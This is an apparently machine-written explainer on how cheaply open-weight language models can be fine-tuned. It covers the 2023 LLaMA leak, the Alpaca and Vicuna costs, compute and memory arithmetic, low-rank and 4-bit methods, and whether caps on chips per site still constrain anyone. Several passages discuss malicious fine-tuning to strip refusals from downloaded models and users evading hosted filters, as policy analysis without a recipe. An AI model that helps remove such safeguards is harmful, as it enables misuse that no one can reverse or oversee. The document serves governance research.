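# Fine-tuning open-weight AI models as a low-compute path to dangerous capability

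## What model weights, fine-tuning and facility caps are

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a comparatively small set of examples or tasks to change what the model does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Anyone can do either with an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters anyone may download, whether or not its code and data are public. Fine-tuning usually takes little computing compared with training the original model. Some AI governance proposals would limit how many AI chips anyone may gather at one site, and they rely on advanced models taking a lot of computing to build. Whether such limits still protect anyone once a capable model is in circulation depends on how much computing fine-tuning takes and what it can achieve.

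### Weights and how training sets them

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple processing units. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to what the trainers want. The model's skills are stored in the weights rather than written into the program, so anyone who has the weights file can run the model and, with enough chips, alter it.

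The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer trains the network to predict each next token in a text, over trillions of tokens. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Meta, the pretrained model had learned a great deal about language and the world but did not yet follow instructions or behave as an assistant should.

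All later training that changes the weights is post-training. Developers train the model on worked examples of good answers, or adjust the weights towards the answers that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests largely at this stage, which is when Meta did its safety training. Fine-tuning is a kind of post-training, and the mathematics is the same whether the developer does it before release or someone else does it a year later. Researchers call it malicious fine-tuning when that other person aims to remove the refusals or to raise the model's skill in a hazardous field.

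The term "base model" is used in two ways. Many developers reserve it for a model that has only been pretrained. NVIDIA, for instance, released both pretrained and post-trained weights for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and called only the pretrained weights "base". For someone adapting a model, the base is whichever set of trained weights they start from, so either set of Nemotron weights could be the base.

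Nemotron contains 550 billion weights but uses only about 55 billion of them for any one token, because its network includes many sub-networks and sends each token through a few. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, and the 55 billion are the model's active parameters. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, but all 550 billion weights have to fit in accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips.

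Pretraining takes so much compute because it uses so many tokens. For each training token, the chips run a calculation forward through the active parameters and then backward to work out how each weight should change. The total compute therefore grows roughly with the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Fine-tuning the same model involves the same number of active parameters but far fewer tokens.

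Few developers publish the split, but *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a much smaller model, does. Pretraining took about 235,000 chip-hours and post-training about 4,000. Most of the remaining chip-hours went to an intermediate stage. The gap is wider when measured in arithmetic operations, because the chips ran far below full speed during post-training, which accounted for well under 1 percent of total operations. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues cite a similar estimate for fine-tuning in general in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, typically below 1 percent of the original training compute.

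That ratio no longer holds for every developer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the company pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens and then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. The model's capabilities kept improving as Reflection spent more computation on this stage, with no sign of a plateau. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Narrow adaptation still takes little compute, but the post-training that leading developers now do takes much more. A limit on chips per site would certainly have obstructed Reflection's reinforcement learning, but Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the finished model for free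 without repeating that training.

### Renting a model and holding one

Most people reach the strongest models through a website or a programming interface. The user sends text, the company's computers run the model and return text, and the weights never leave the company. The company can screen requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts, fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models this way, has banned and reported accounts that it caught misusing them. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the altered weights on their own machines and can inspect the training examples. Users do get past these safeguards with cleverly worded requests, but the company may notice and respond.

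Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, without logs or accounts. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so the holder can leave them out. The refusals are in the weights themselves, which the holder can retrain. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, New York University professor Justin Cappos compared a model to a helper, saying that some companies control every dealing you have with the helper, while others offer one that "you just get to take home". Running a model can be slightly harder than this suggests, because the largest ones need several expensive chips, though such chips are commonly available to rent.

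A release also cannot be undone. The developer can take down the download page or publish a corrected version, but neither step affects the copies on other people's disks or the variants others have made from them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models have "no undo button". A licence can forbid misuse, and a court might punish someone who breaks it, but neither deletes the file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks spread across countries and nobody can reverse them. The same applies to weights that are leaked or stolen.

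### Measuring computation

The standard unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The total FLOP of a training run measures how much computation it used, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare total FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP per second to the car's speed.

Analysts commonly measure computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, with each number stored in 16 binary digits. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents has the computing power of 5,000 H100s, whatever chips it uses.

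Meta estimated that pretraining its largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed would need about 1,200 years to do that much computation, and 16,000 of them would need four weeks. In practice the run would take longer, because chips spend a good part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Meta's 2024 run was large even among open-weight models, so it doesn't set a minimum. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a smaller run for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which trained on almost as many tokens but still needed 2,048 specialised chips. Its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion weights per token, helped make this possible.

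### Limits on runs and limits on sites

Governments and researchers have proposed two kinds of limit on computation that are easily confused. A training threshold is a total number of FLOP above which a training run is banned or must be reported and monitored. A facility cap limits how many chips anyone may have at one site, or how fast the links between those chips may be. Some caps are absolute, and others apply only to sites without registration and monitoring. A facility cap restricts how fast a training run can go, not its total FLOP.

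A facility's size doesn't determine whether it crosses a training threshold. An enormous data centre can stay under any threshold by doing only short runs, or by only serving existing models to users, while a small site can in principle exceed one if it runs for long enough. A hundred H100s would eventually reach Meta's total, but they would need about twelve years at full speed, by which time the model would be outdated. A facility cap therefore limits large training runs by making them too slow to be worthwhile, without forbidding any particular run. It has little effect on small runs.

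Papers do not always distinguish between these terms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses "compute threshold" for a limit on either total operations or operations per second. Laws have so far mostly used total operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. The cluster requirement was closer to a rule about sites. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also contains a training threshold.

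Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for which operations count toward a fine-tuned model's total. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, whereas the AI Act adds up everything done to improve a model before its deployment, including fine-tuning. If a rule counts only the new operations, most fine-tuning will fall far below its threshold. If it adds the base model's total, it will cover even trivial adaptations of a large model. California's legislature tried a compromise in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. Under the final text, a fine-tuned version of a regulated model became a new regulated model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than 10 million dollars. Otherwise, it remained a derivative of the original. The operations threshold was about four-fifths of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3's largest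 model, so practically no adaptation by an outsider would have reached it.

### Why anyone proposed limiting chips

Chips are harder to copy and easier to see than software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that outsiders can detect large-scale training because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Because chips are physical objects, governments can keep them from particular buyers, and officials can count them and measure what they do. The paper also notes that a handful of firms control key steps in making them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them.

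The chips also have to sit close together, at least for the largest runs. In pretraining, each chip handles a share of the data or the model and must exchange results with the others before each update to the weights. Slow links would leave the chips idle, so developers put them in one building, or a few neighbouring ones, with very fast connections. An inspector checking for frontier training can therefore look for such a building. This approach has become a little less reliable because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, methods for spreading training over several data centres have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities.

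The most detailed proposal of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses both sorts of limit. It is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects AI much more capable than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. The treaty sets a threshold on the total FLOP used in training. It also limits chips outside monitored sites, because inspectors cannot verify a training run on machines they do not know about. Scher and colleagues say verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. They wrote the draft mainly to prevent the creation of more capable models, and it lets people keep using existing ones.

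*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which argues for controlling hardware, notes that restricting access to trained models is much harder than restricting access to chips. A facility cap limits the training of base models, which takes thousands of chips and months of work. Fine-tuning starts from a base model that someone else has already trained, and it may need so few chips that the cap never applies.

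## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and the fine-tuning that followed

The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in early 2023, and within a month people had built chatbots on the model for a few hundred dollars each. LLaMA was the first generation of the family that later included Llama 3. Meta and two of the teams that adapted LLaMA published what they had spent, which allows an unusually clean comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning costs.

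### A restricted release and a leak

Meta announced four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). It wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to train or run the largest models, and it pointed out that small models trained on a lot of text are easier to retrain and fine-tune. It did not make the weights public. The licence forbade commercial use, and researchers at universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories had to apply for access, which Meta granted case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

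Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the model with 13 billion weights could run on a single chip and beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks. They also hoped that releasing the models would reduce future carbon emissions, "since the training is already done". Anyone who obtained the weights without Meta's approval would also avoid that training.

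On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People downloading a torrent share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that Meta still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", in a post that Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reproduces from an article in The Verge.

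Meta then tried to remove the copies it could find. It asked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to take down a page offering LLaMA. In *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member there posting as osanseviero told users that Meta considered the page an unauthorised distribution of its property. On 20 March, a contractor sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice on behalf of Meta (2023) about one repository. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, the original and 402 copies that users had made of it. Some people replied that copyright does not protect model weights, since an automatic process produces them.

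A takedown notice only works on a company that hosts files and responds to legal demands. The torrent had no central host, and by 20 March people had been downloading LLaMA from it for more than two weeks, so Meta could not remove those copies.

### Phones, hobby computers and Alpaca

LLaMA spread quickly to ordinary hardware, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded day by day in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On Saturday 11 March, someone reported running the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer, with 4 gigabytes of memory. It took ten seconds per token, or about 17 minutes for a 100-token answer. On Sunday, another programmer released a simple way to run LLaMA on a home computer. By Tuesday, LLaMA was producing one token per second on an old Pixel 5 phone.

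This was possible because people had shrunk the file. The smallest model takes up about 13 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.4 at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy. These programmers were only running the model, which takes less memory and computation than changing it.

On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a team at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions paired with suitable responses (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). Unlike the pretrained LLaMA, Alpaca usually did what the user asked.

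The Stanford team probably did not need the leak, since as academics they could apply for access under Meta's programme. They thanked Meta for releasing the models and asked it for guidance before publishing any altered weights of their own. But the leak widened the range of people who could copy their work, because anyone could find the starting weights by the time Taori and colleagues published their method and data. They acknowledged that a public recipe would help more people build such models, "including bad actors", though it might also prompt others to work on defences. They thought that once the recipe was out, publishing the data and code added little further risk because the recipe was so simple.

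### Chips, hours and dollars

Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, or 24 chip-hours. Taori and colleagues put the cost at under 100 dollars at most cloud providers. Touvron and colleagues give 82,432 chip-hours for pretraining the same LLaMA, on the same kind of chip with the same memory, so we can divide one by the other:

82,432 ÷ 24 ≈ 3,400

Fine-tuning therefore took about 0.03 percent of the chip time of pretraining. Eight A100s fit in a single server. The A100 is an older chip, about a third as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the eight together equaled roughly 2.5 H100s. At the price the Stanford team paid, the 82,432 chip-hours of pretraining would have cost up to about 340,000 dollars.

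Both figures are incomplete. Meta's covers only the final training run. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the whole family used 2,048 A100s for about five months, or around 7 million chip-hours, roughly four times the total for the four final runs. The Stanford figure covers one training run and excludes any failed attempts. Counting everything would probably change the ratio, but only an enormous change would matter. Even if the Stanford team had made a hundred attempts, it would have used 3 percent of the chip time of Meta's final pretraining run.

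The larger omission from the 24 chip-hours is the computation OpenAI spent training the model that generated Alpaca's data. The Stanford team took 175 example instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project and gave them to text-davinci-003, a strong OpenAI model of the time. That model generated the other examples for just under 500 dollars, so most of Alpaca's 600-dollar budget went on buying text from a better model. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research.

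Some people in AI safety thought this method of copying was the most important thing about Alpaca. A commenter on LessWrong quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that people did not realise "what a big deal" it was that Stanford had cheaply tuned a model on the output of a stronger one. If the method worked in general, any company that sold access to its model would be giving competitors a cheap way to copy its abilities, even if its weights never leaked.

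Other teams soon followed. On 30 March, researchers from several universities, mostly in California, released a larger chatbot called Vicuna, described in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). They fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The work took eight A100s one day and cost about 300 dollars. Meta used 135,168 chip-hours to pretrain that version, about 700 times the 192 used to fine-tune it. The gap is smaller than Alpaca's because the Vicuna team trained on far more text. Unlike the Stanford team, they released their fine-tuned weights straight away.

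### Whether the copies matched ChatGPT

In a blind comparison of Alpaca and text-davinci-003, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test questions covered tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. With 179 judgements, chance could move the result by about seven percentage points either way. Taori and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary, said it might be limited in scale and diversity, and did not claim to have matched ChatGPT. They also reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974.

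The Stanford researchers had put a demonstration online with a content filter and a hidden watermark in its output, but soon took it down. They cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said the demonstration had mostly served its purpose. Closing it stopped people from using Stanford's copy, but the data, the method and the torrent of LLaMA's weights remained public.

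The Vicuna team made the bolder claim that their chatbot reached more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. They had asked GPT-4 to mark each model's answers to 80 questions, with up to ten points per answer, and Vicuna got 638 points in total to ChatGPT's 693. But LLaMA without any fine-tuning got 513 in a separate comparison, about three-quarters of ChatGPT's score, so a high percentage on this scale means much less than it seems to. LMSYS described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at marking code and mathematics, but the 90 percent figure was repeated more widely than these warnings.

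Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims more carefully in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Seven of the eight researchers had used a similar approach to build Koala, another chatbot based on LLaMA. The team fine-tuned models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights on varying amounts of ChatGPT output. In blind comparisons, about 70 paid raters judged around 70 percent of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

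They then tested the models on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, which have right and wrong answers. Training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations had left the models no better than before, or made them worse, on every one. The raters had been judging style, since the trained models answered in ChatGPT's confident tone and with its tidy lists, and people without expertise in a subject could not easily tell when the content was wrong.

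The exception was narrow training. Gudibande and colleagues also trained models on 6,000 examples of one particular kind of question, short factual queries of the sort found in a benchmark called Natural Questions. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |
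| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

So the larger model closed 7 of the 11 points between itself and ChatGPT on that one task. Someone who wants a model for a harmful purpose probably cares about one field rather than general ability, so the last column is more worrying. But the task only tests trivia, and doing well on it is weak evidence that the same approach would teach a model a long and difficult practical skill.

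Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, and that a little fine-tuning mainly helps the model use what it learned there. A result in the LLaMA paper fits this view. When Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on instructions, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 63.4 to 68.9 percent. The smallest LLaMA scored 35.1 percent, so the gap between the smallest and largest models was about five times the gain from fine-tuning.

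This is the best argument from the episode for controlling pretraining, since people with a weak base model could not turn it into a strong one for a few hundred dollars. It also implies that losing control of a strong base model is dangerous, because the expensive training is already done. But the study covers only small models and simple methods. It did not test reinforcement learning, which has since become a major source of improvement for leading developers. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a review, repeated that imitation models lag in factuality and problem solving, but it relied on the same study and added no new test.

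### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican of a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023) they accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful assessment of the risk, and said it should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, whether it had tracked misuse since, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers. They also wrote that open models let more people look for flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field.

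They offered little evidence of actual harm. They cited people who had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and conversations, and the withdrawal of the Alpaca demonstration. Their main complaint was about what LLaMA would write on request. It wrote a note from a supposed son begging a parent for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

That comparison was fair to users, but it can mislead about fine-tuning. The LLaMA models that Meta shared had only been pretrained and had not been trained to refuse requests, so nobody had to remove a safeguard to get the note. The early fine-tuning made the models more likely to refuse. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text than the original LLaMA because they had picked up some of ChatGPT's tendency to decline requests. The episode therefore gives no evidence about how much compute it takes to remove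 refusals from a model that has them.

VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that supporters of open-source AI saw the letter, sent while Congress was considering how to regulate AI, as a threat. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

### Why the lack of a disaster is weak evidence

No public account links a catastrophe to LLaMA or to anything built from it. People who favour open weights can reasonably point to this, since some of the warnings in March 2023 were dire. A catastrophe would have been hard to miss, but small harms could easily go unrecorded, because someone who writes scam emails on their own computer leaves no log for a company to find.

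The leaked LLaMA models could not have given much help to someone trying to make a pathogen or break into a well-defended network, however they were fine-tuned. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, the model behind Alpaca scored 35.1 percent. It solved 10.5 percent of a set of short programming problems on the first try and 2.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. The largest LLaMA solved 23.7 and 10.6 percent of the same two sets. The lack of a disaster after the leak is consistent with open weights being safe in general, but also with these weights being too weak to be dangerous.

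People who download an open-weight model in 2026 start with a far stronger model than LLaMA. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 17 times as many tokens as Meta used for the largest LLaMA. The cost ratio from 2023 may well hold for such models, but the reassuring safety record from that time is not evidence that they are safe.

### From leak to open release

After the leak, Meta made its next models more widely available. On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, it launched Llama 2 with Microsoft, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, and most companies could use them commercially. In August the Vicuna team released a new version of their chatbot built on Llama 2.

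Meta also released chat versions of Llama 2 that it had trained to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who wanted to misuse these models had a reason to fine-tune the refusals away, which the people who adapted the first LLaMA had not had.

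## How much compute and memory a fine-tuning run needs

Alpaca's fine-tuning run took 24 chip-hours on a model with 7 billion weights. For other models, a short formula gives the number of operations from the active parameters and the tokens processed. This number is usually very small for fine-tuning. Accelerator memory is the harder requirement to meet, because the chips must hold the whole model even for a run that lasts minutes.

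### Counting the operations

When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each active weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so one pass forward through the network takes about 2 × N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. In training, the chips then go backward through the network and do two calculations at every layer, one for the layer's own weights and one for its inputs, which the layer before it needs. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that collects data on AI computation. The backward pass therefore adds 4 × N, and the total is 6 × N per token:

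operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens processed

Tokens processed include repeats, so a run that makes ten passes over a million tokens processes 10 million. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of AI models, counts tokens the same way and includes only the active experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

For the largest Llama 3 model, the rule gives 6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which matches the total Meta reported.

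Fine-tuning a dense model (one that uses every weight for every token) with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens of text, or roughly a hundred novels, takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations. An H100 running at peak speed would finish in 71 minutes, but real chips spend part of their time waiting. Epoch AI recommends assuming 30 percent of peak for language models, which makes the run about four hours long. At $2 per H100-hour, a recent rental price, it would cost about $8.

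Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 1.5 million times as many as the fine-tuning run. This would take about 670 years on a single H100 running at 30 percent of its peak speed, or four months on 2,000 of them.

A recent case supports the 30 percent figure. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the training of a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. The main pretraining run processed 5.5 trillion tokens and used 512 H100s for 9.5 days and then 1,024 for 35 days, about 977,000 chip-hours in all. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^24 operations, 30 percent of what those chips could have done at full speed in that time, which includes crashes and restarts.

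Utilisation varies more in small runs. Epoch AI thinks even a single chip is very unlikely to exceed 75 percent, and a carelessly organised run might reach only 10 percent. The four-hour run in the example could therefore take anywhere from one and a half to twelve hours, but the cost would still be trivial.

### Why memory runs out before operations do

The model doesn't fit on one H100, although the four-hour estimate assumed it would. Its 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

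Memory is a much bigger problem for the largest open-weight models. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a mixture of experts with 1.05 trillion weights. The weights have been available for anyone to download since 29 October 2026, under a licence that allows further training, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the number of active parameters as 52 billion. By the formula, training it on 10 million tokens takes 3.1 × 10^18 operations, or about three hours on one H100. That is less than the dense 70-billion model needs, although Large 4 has fifteen times as many weights. All of those weights still have to be in memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

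The table gives the size of the weights alone, with the number of H100s needed to hold them in brackets.

| Model | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion weights | 140 GB (2) | 70 GB (1) | 35 GB (1) |
| Mistral Large 3, 675 billion | 1,350 GB (17) | 675 GB (9) | 338 GB (5) |
| Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB (27) | 1,050 GB (14) | 525 GB (7) |

Mistral's hardware advice for its previous model agrees with this arithmetic. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends, for the 8-bit version, a single server of H200s or B200s, which have more memory than H100s. A server usually holds eight chips, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, slightly less than the 675 that the 8-bit version needs. The 4-bit version fits on a server of H100s or older A100s.

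Ordinary training needs several times more memory than this. A common setup stores each weight at both 16 and 32 bits, so that rounding doesn't erase very small changes. It also stores the latest correction for each weight and two running averages of past corrections, which steady the training. This totals about 16 bytes per weight. The 70-billion model therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, or 14 H100s, and Large 4 needs 16,800 gigabytes, or 210 H100s, not counting the intermediate results that the backward pass uses.

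Fourteen H100s running at 30 percent of their peak would process the 10 million tokens in 17 minutes. For Large 4, 210 H100s would take less than a minute. Real runs would be slower because the chips would spend much of their time exchanging data. Even so, almost all of the chips are there for their memory. A trainer can also use fewer chips by keeping some of the data in a server's ordinary memory, which makes the run much slower, or by shrinking what has to be stored, which is now the usual approach.

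### Low-rank updates and lower precision

The weights in a layer form large grids of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original matrix and trains two much thinner ones, whose product is added to the original as a correction.

A square matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns contains 64 million numbers. If the correction to it is the product of an 8,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 8,000 matrix, the trainer has to adjust only 128,000 numbers, or 0.2 percent as many. The inner dimension, here 8, is called the rank. Trainers often adapt only some of the model's matrices, which reduces the share further. *FinLoRA* (2024), a paper on adapting models to financial tasks, trained 22 million numbers in a version of Llama 3 with 70.6 billion weights, or about 0.03 percent. At 16 bytes each, the trainable numbers and everything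 stored alongside them take up about 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 1,120 for training every weight.

Freezing the original weights also reduces the arithmetic. The chips skip the part of the backward pass that computes corrections to those weights, so the factor of 6 falls to about 4. The finished correction has 22 million numbers, which take up only 45 megabytes at 16 bits each, so people who already have the base model can share an adaptation by email or in a chat group.

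The frozen weights still have to be in memory, but storing them at lower precision reduces the space they take. At 4 bits, the software rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels and stores a scale for each small block of weights. Rounding would ruin the tiny adjustments that training makes, so the trainable correction stays at higher precision.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) combined low-rank updates with 4-bit weights to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on one chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. Training its best model took 24 hours. *ModuLoRA* (2023) found that fine-tuning the 65-billion-weight LLaMA with low-rank updates needed 360 gigabytes at full precision, 37 at 4 bits and 22 at 2 bits. The 2-bit version would fit on a good gaming graphics card. These figures are close to a minimum, because the measurements used one text at a time, none longer than 128 tokens, and longer texts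 leave more intermediate results to store. *FinLoRA* measured 43 gigabytes for the 70-billion-weight Llama at 4 bits, 8 more than the weights take up, which still leaves almost half of an H100's memory free.

In theory, the same approach would make it possible to fine-tune Mistral Large 4 on one server. Its weights take 525 gigabytes at 4 bits, which would leave 115 gigabytes on eight H100s for the correction and the intermediate results. That might be tight for long texts, and training a large mixture of experts over several chips is more awkward than training a dense model. A server of newer chips would have much more room.

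Both methods reduce quality somewhat. A low-rank correction can hold less new information, so it suits a change of style or a narrow skill better than a large body of knowledge, and full fine-tuning tends to do better when there is plenty of training data. The harm from rounding depends on the model and the task. Dettmers reported that 4-bit training matched the performance of 16-bit training, and that his best model reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna team's test. But LLaMA without fine-tuning scored well over half as high as ChatGPT on that test, so the test may not detect modest losses in quality.

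Developers also report some damage from quantization. On its page for the 4-bit version, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, Mistral AI warns that performance drops on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens and advises using the 8-bit weights for those. It also mentions a minor loss on image tests. Someone asking short questions would hardly notice, but someone who wants the model to work through a large body of code might.

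### Running the adapted model

An adapted model is useful only to someone who can run it. Running it takes only the forward pass, or about 2 × N operations per token, so generating 30 million tokens takes about as many operations as training on 10 million.

Memory speed limits how fast a model can write, because the chip has to read the active weights from memory again for each new token. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so with a 70-gigabyte model it can produce at most 48 tokens per second for one user. That is faster than most people read, but it leaves nearly all of the chip's arithmetic units idle. When the chip handles many conversations at once, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them, which is why companies with many customers can run models cheaply. Mistral AI charges $2.10 per million tokens that Large 4 writes and $0.70 per million that it reads. Someone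 running a private copy for a few people would pay more per token, since they rent the server whether or not it is busy.

According to news.at, the model card's examples for Large 4 all use eight chips. At 8 bits, that means 131 gigabytes per chip, within the H200's 141 gigabytes.

A person who can run a model at 8 bits usually has enough memory for small, low-rank fine-tuning at 4 bits. The 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 70 gigabytes to run at 8 bits, and FinLoRA's low-rank training at 4 bits needed 43.

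### Why reinforcement learning costs more

When a model trains on fixed examples, the answers are already written and the chips only have to process them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the chips then train the model on all of them to make the successful ones more likely. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates the compute this takes for a model with 4 billion weights by adding the compute for generating every answer to the compute for an update on all the generated tokens.

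The 10 million tokens in the earlier example could be 10,000 worked answers of 1,000 tokens each. Suppose instead that the 70-billion model makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems, and that each attempt is 2,000 tokens long because the model reasons before answering. Training on the resulting 160 million tokens takes 16 times as many operations as training on the fixed examples, or 63 hours of an H100's time at 30 percent of peak. Generating the tokens takes only a third as many operations as training on them, but it runs at a lower share of peak. At 10 percent, it would take another 63 hours. The total for a single pass through the problems is 126 chip-hours, about 32 times as many as the fixed-example run needs. All of these numbers are assumptions, but the conclusion that training on a model's own attempts takes more compute than training on fixed examples is reliable.

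The share of a run spent generating attempts varies between published runs. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion weights, to reason and write in Cantonese. Generating attempts took 81 percent of the time in the main reinforcement learning stage for the smaller model and 87 percent for the larger. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) tested a related method that also trains a model on its own attempts. For a model with 8 billion weights, generation took 1.6 chip-hours and the updates took 2.1, while for another with 7 billion, generation took 9.9 and the updates took 4.1.

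The attempts also need memory while the model is writing them, and storing the model at lower precision leaves more room for them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, puts the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits, which leaves most of an 80-gigabyte chip free for the attempts.

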